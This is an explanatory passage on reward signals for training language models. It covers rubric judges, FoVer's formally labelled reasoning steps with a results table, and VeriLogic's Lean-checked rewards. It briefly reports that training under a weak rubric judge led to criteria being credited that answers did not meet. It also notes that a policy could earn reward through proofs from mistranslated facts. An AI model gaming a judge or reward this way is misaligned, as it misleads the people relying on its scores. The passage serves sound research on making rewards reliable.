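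A *rubric* is meant to give such tasks some of the clarity of a specification. It lists criteria, such as that a medical answer should mention when to see a doctor, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. In a medical experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a weak judge became less reliable as training went on. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, other judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric, like an incomplete specification, left out much of what makes an answer good.

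### Formal labels for ordinary language

Training a learned reward model on a formal checker's labels could combine the model's wide coverage with the checker's reliability. Kamoi and colleagues trained models this way, using a method called FoVer. They had language models write step-by-step solutions to formal logic problems and used the solver Z3 to label each step. For arithmetic word problems, they used the proof assistant Isabelle in the same way.

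Suppose the given facts are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and the model has to prove C. Its first step derives B from A and "A implies B". Z3 finds no case in which both premises are true and B is false, so the step counts as correct. The second step derives C from B and "A implies B". Z3 finds a counterexample, with A and B true and C false, so the step counts as wrong. C does follow from the given facts, but the model cited "A implies B" instead of "B implies C". A rollout estimate would probably miss this error, because the solution ends with the right conclusion.

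The resulting data has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, and the labelling needed no annotators or extra completions. Kamoi and colleagues trained two models on it and then tested them on problems in ordinary language. Each model had to choose the best of seven solutions, and the table shows how often the chosen solution was right:

| Type of problem | Llama 3.1 8B before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B before | After |
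|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Specialist knowledge, without mathematics | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Schedules, tracking objects and sorting words | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

Formal training improved scores on informal text, but usually by only one or two points. All the large gains were for Llama, although one of its scores fell. Both models improved much more at finding errors in individual steps of human-labelled maths solutions. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, Llama rose from 67.4 to 77.3 and Qwen from 75.9 to 85.8.

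As a side effect, training on the formal labels also lowered the model's score for an acceptable step. One solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which did no harm because the problem asked for a whole number. The untrained Llama model gave the step 1.00, and the trained one gave it 0.68. Such rounding would be an error in a formal proof but is normal in ordinary mathematical writing. A reward model made stricter in this way could train a policy to avoid harmless shortcuts.

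All of these tasks have right answers, so the results give no reason to expect better judgement of tone or helpfulness. Kamoi and colleagues also didn't use their models as rewards for training a policy. The two reward models in *SWE-RM* were nearly equal at choosing solutions but performed very differently as rewards, so FoVer's results on selection don't show how well it would work as a reward.

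Another combination keeps the checker in the training loop and applies it to the parts of an informal answer that it can test. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a claim is true, false or undetermined, given some facts in ordinary language. Each answer contains a case for the claim and a case against it, each with a Lean proof, and an argument that the facts don't settle the matter. Every token gets an advantage for the final answer, and the tokens in each part get a second advantage for that part alone, which depends partly on whether Lean accepts the proof.

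Suppose only one of four answers reaches the right conclusion, and the only valid proof for the claim is in one of the other three. If the two advantages count equally and nothing else affects them, the tokens in the part containing the valid proof get −0.58 for the wrong conclusion and +1.73 for the proof, or +1.15 in total. The parts around it don't get the +1.73. Average accuracy on six logic benchmarks was 1.8% to 6.4% above the strongest competing methods, depending on the model. The finished system also lets the model repair a rejected proof up to three times, so the reward may account for only some of this improvement.

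Lean can check a proof only after a program translates the facts and the claim into Lean, and a valid proof from mistranslated facts would still earn the reward. The argument that the facts don't settle the matter has no proof for Lean to check, so its reward depends on the known answer and on whether the argument is consistent with the rest of the output.
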